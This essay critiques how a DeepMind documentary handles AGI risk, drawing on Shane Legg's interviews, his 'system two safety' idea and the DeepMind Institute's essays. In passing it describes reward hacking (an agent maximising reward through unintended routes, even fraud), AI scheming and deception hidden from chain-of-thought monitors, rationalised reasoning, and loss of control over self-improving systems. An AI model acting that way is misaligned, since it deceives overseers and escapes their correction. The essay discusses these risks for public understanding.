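His view of technology conflicts with the gunpowder line, and with a remark half an hour later that technology "always embeds our values". Nobody in the film discusses this disagreement, though it affects how much responsibility developers bear. If technology is neutral, a developer can leave most of the responsibility to governments and users, but if design favours some uses over others, the developer shares the blame for those uses. The exchange about Google is also out of date. In February 2025, before most viewers saw the film, Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to pursue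 AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and Manyika announced the revised principles together.

Another speaker says that DeepMind's work seems like the Manhattan Project and compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Someone, probably Hassabis, replies that Oppenheimer and his colleagues got caught up in the excitement and thought about the morals too late. The same speaker says that scientists should first study a powerful technology in controlled conditions, and that "move fast and break things" is exactly the wrong approach.

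This is a reasonable answer, but half an hour earlier in the film, someone at DeepMind used the same comparison as a boast, calling the first recruits a "Manhattan Project, if you like" to solve AI. The project is also an awkward model for caution, since the people behind it hurried because they feared a German bomb.

### The warnings about AGI itself

At 1:00:23 a speaker recalls being asked what happens if AGI turns out to be far away. The speaker says the worry is instead that AGI is coming "faster than we can really prepare for". The next speaker says it feels like a race. Neither explains who else is racing or what DeepMind would do differently with more time.

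Three minutes later, while Alpha discusses Michelangelo's "The Creation of Adam", a speaker predicts that AGI will divide human history into before and after. Speakers then discuss what goals such a system should have. If its top-level goal is to keep humans happy, one asks, "which set of humans? What does happiness mean?" Others ask what it would mean to give machines our values, and whether making them seem humanlike exploits a human weakness. Brief clips follow about lost jobs and disinformation, and of protesters shouting "Pause AI!"

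The question about happiness is the closest these passages come to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. Developers have to choose the right goal and also get the system to adopt it, and training may teach it a slightly different goal that happens to earn the same reward. The film has a harmless illustration of how this could start, though Kohs presents it as a triumph. DQN, trained only to maximise its score in Breakout, learned without being told to dig a tunnel round the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the back. A system running a company's accounts might also find an unexpected way to maximise its reward, one that involves fraud.

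At 1:06:21, a speaker says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at DeepMind or not", so "we better create institutions to protect us". A voice says that this will need global coordination, that humanity seems to be getting worse at that, and that more people need to take it seriously. A speaker says twice, "It worries me." The film then compares the situation to getting an email that a superior alien civilisation is on its way, in which case every government would hold emergency meetings.

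Half a minute after this passage ends, Hassabis tells colleagues to "double down and go as fast as possible". He is talking about AlphaFold, so he isn't contradicting the warnings, but the line is oddly placed.

### Which of these lines are Legg's?

No source names Legg as the speaker of any of the film's lines about risk. The line most likely to be his is the appeal at 1:06:35 for "a lot more people really taking this seriously". In December 2025, he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that nowhere near enough people were thinking about what AGI means for their own fields and that "we need a lot more people doing that". The wording is close, and if the line is his, "It worries me" probably is too. But Hassabis or several of their colleagues could easily have said the same. The line about AGI coming anyway is even harder to attribute, since "we do it here" shows only that the speaker worked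 at DeepMind.

The alien comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his book "Human Compatible" (2019), aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. The film's version has the same email and the same "superior alien civilization", so the speaker is very probably Russell. He has also often asked how people could keep power for ever over machines more powerful than they are, which makes him the likely speaker at 35:12. If so, two of the film's strongest warnings come from someone outside DeepMind.

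### What follows if AGI is coming anyway?

The speaker at 1:06:21 concludes only that society needs protective institutions, which follows easily enough. A viewer may well also hear a much weaker argument, that DeepMind might as well carry on if stopping would change nothing. Even if AGI is certain to arrive, its date isn't fixed, and each laboratory's work may bring the date closer, which is what worries the speaker at 1:00:23.

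The film contains some evidence for this objection. One speaker calls AlphaGo's success China's "Sputnik moment" and says it launched an AI space race. The conversation that got Musk thinking about AI may have had a similar effect, since he went on to help found OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main rivals. Towards the end, someone compares progress to a boulder rolling down a hill "that we've kicked off", which makes it hard for them to argue that the progress would have happened anyway.

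DeepMind was never the only source of progress. OpenAI did more than DeepMind to show how capable a system could become by learning from internet text, the approach that a speaker in the film thinks "might just work". Without DeepMind, other companies would probably have made the same progress, perhaps some years later.

The usual reply to the objection is that a careful developer can shape AGI better by being among the leaders in building it than by staying out. It can test the strongest systems, pay safety researchers and get a hearing from governments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, the podcast's host calls Legg one of the big reasons that AI is "in remarkably good shape overall". That is one admirer's opinion, but it describes the kind of benefit that would support the reply.

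The disagreement depends on the size of two effects that nobody has measured, but invented numbers can illustrate them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful laboratory builds AGI first and 20% if a careless one does. If DeepMind's participation raises the chance that a careful laboratory builds it first from 30% to 60%, the overall risk falls by three percentage points. But if DeepMind also brings AGI forward by two years, and each lost year of preparation adds two points, the net effect is a one-point increase in risk. Dwarkesh Patel raised the same trade-off on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, when he asked Legg whether DeepMind had sped up capabilities or safety more.

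Legg sounds less fatalistic than the speaker in the film. He told Fry that ethical superintelligence becomes a pressing problem "if we can't stop the development" because of global competition, so he leaves open whether it can be stopped. Constantin reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down. He wanted companies to slow releases of the most advanced models without pausing research altogether. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and according to 凤凰网科技 he added that the industry still had to discuss seriously how to carry it out. If companies can choose to slow down, they have some control over when AGI arrives.

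### Extinction, in Legg's own words

Outside the film, Legg has been much blunter about how badly AGI could go. In a LessWrong Q&A in June 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, Alexander Kruel, a regular contributor to the site, asked him how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the period. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

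The question was about the risk if developers did the job badly, so this isn't his overall estimate, and such a wide range mostly shows that he didn't know. Still, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He worried that once mainstream researchers took the problem seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. The film's line about a race describes something Legg had feared more than a decade earlier.

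He did not drop the subject as the company grew. In May 2023, according to The Cognitive Revolution, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed it too. The statement gives no probability and recommends no policy, so it is a weaker commitment than it may sound. But it includes the word "extinction", which nobody uses in the film's two risk passages.

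That October, in a TED conference conversation titled *The transformative potential of AGI*, Legg and Anderson (2023) discussed what the world might look like after AGI and how to build it safely and ethically. TED promises "limitless possibilities" in its description and mentions safety only in the last few words. Legg has also appeared in a more alarming AI documentary. Briefly's *I saw the AI apocalypse documentary* quotes him telling the filmmakers, "This is just a warmup," and saying that the really powerful systems are coming "quite soon".

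### Safety by reasoning

Legg made his most detailed proposal for making AGI safe in the 2025 interview with Fry. He calls it "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (system one) and slow, deliberate thinking (system two). Developers would have an AI reason through an ethical problem step by step instead of relying on its first reaction. It would set out the situation, list the possible actions, predict their consequences and compare them with a set of norms. Today's reasoning models write out such steps, known as a chain of thought, and people can monitor them.

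His example is lying. A simple rule forbids it, but lying may be right if it would save the life of someone bad people are looking for. A system that reasons can recognise this exception. Legg thinks such a system could in principle become more ethical than people, because it could apply its principles more consistently and perhaps reason about them at a superhuman level.

This is attractive because safety might then improve along with capability. The host of The Cognitive Revolution took a similar idea from Legg's 2023 interview, and hoped Legg was right that alignment gets easier in some ways as models become more sophisticated. But a system could understand ethics without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong. Greater intelligence could also help a system produce respectable reasons for something it was going to do anyway.

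Legg sees part of this difficulty. He said developers must check that the written reasoning accurately reflects what the system is "really trying to do", and he also wants tools for looking inside the system. He cares about intentions because a system that causes harm by accident while trying to do the right thing is much less worrying than one that means to cause it. He also conceded that there is no single human ethics, and that a system would have to know how norms differ between places. That doesn't quite answer the film's question, "which set of humans?", because a system that knew what everyone thinks would still need to know whom to obey when they disagree.

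Legg also says that DeepMind tests whether people can trick a model into helping with bioweapons or hacking, and may decide not to release it. After release, he says, the company monitors the model and can withdraw it if failures become unacceptable. He doesn't promise complete safety, and says a surgeon who called an operation 100% safe wouldn't be telling the truth. The comparison works better for present models than for superintelligence, because a failed operation harms one patient who agreed to the risk, while a superintelligence could harm many people who didn't.

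### An institute, if not yet a protective one

The DeepMind Institute is the part of Legg's record closest to the film's call for institutions. In the launch essay, he, Manyika and Hassabis name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, as Constantin reports, and "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a later one. The later concern is more specific than the film's question about keeping power forever because it gives a mechanism: a system that improves itself may change faster than people can check it. According to Curi, the institute's directors also write that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on what to do.

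Legg is the institute's managing editor, so he has some influence over which arguments it publishes. One of its first essays, by the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is directly relevant to system two safety. They want to keep chains of thought readable so that people can monitor them for scheming and deception. According to 凤凰网科技, they found a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to make reasoning more transparent. They think regulation could help, and that companies can keep building more capable models if they design them to be transparent. So the race that worries people in the film may also undermine the safety method Legg favours.

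Other essays address job losses, a concern the film also raises, and one of them evaluates eleven policies for handling economic disruption. 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026) lists independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models among the institute's first proposals. These would be real protections if governments or companies adopted them, but the institute can't inspect a laboratory or stop a release. It publishes essays, all three of its directors work for Google or its parent company, and its disclaimer says readers shouldn't take the essays as Google's official view.

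### Is the film too soft on risk?

Six and a half minutes is more than the few snippets that Next Best Picture's reviewer complained of, but the complaint is fair about how Kohs uses the time. Most speakers get a sentence or two, and nobody has to answer a follow-up question. The Guardian's reviewer calls the film character-driven rather than a wide-lens overview, which helps to explain its treatment of risk. For instance, the film treats the Oppenheimer comparison as a question about whether Hassabis is conscientious, when the harder question is what would restrain a laboratory whose leader wasn't.

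In Kohs's defence, the company helped a great deal with the film, and he still included the Manhattan Project, the protesters and both of the lines that are probably Russell's. The warnings also have substance. In twenty seconds, the alien comparison makes a strong case for preparing early.

The film's omissions are harder to defend. Nobody in the risk passages gives a probability of disaster, mentions extinction or describes a method of alignment. Kohs may have thought probabilities too speculative, and Legg's range of 5% to 50% would have clarified little. But viewers might have seen the founding story differently if they had known that one of the founders gave that estimate in DeepMind's first year.

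At least one of the methods the film leaves out was simple enough to show. In 2017 Legg co-wrote "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" with other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The system learned to predict the person's choices and used its predictions as the reward, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. This took less than an hour of the person's time, and developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. The backflip would have fitted about half an hour into the film, where Kohs shows simulated figures learning to run an obstacle course with forward speed as the reward.
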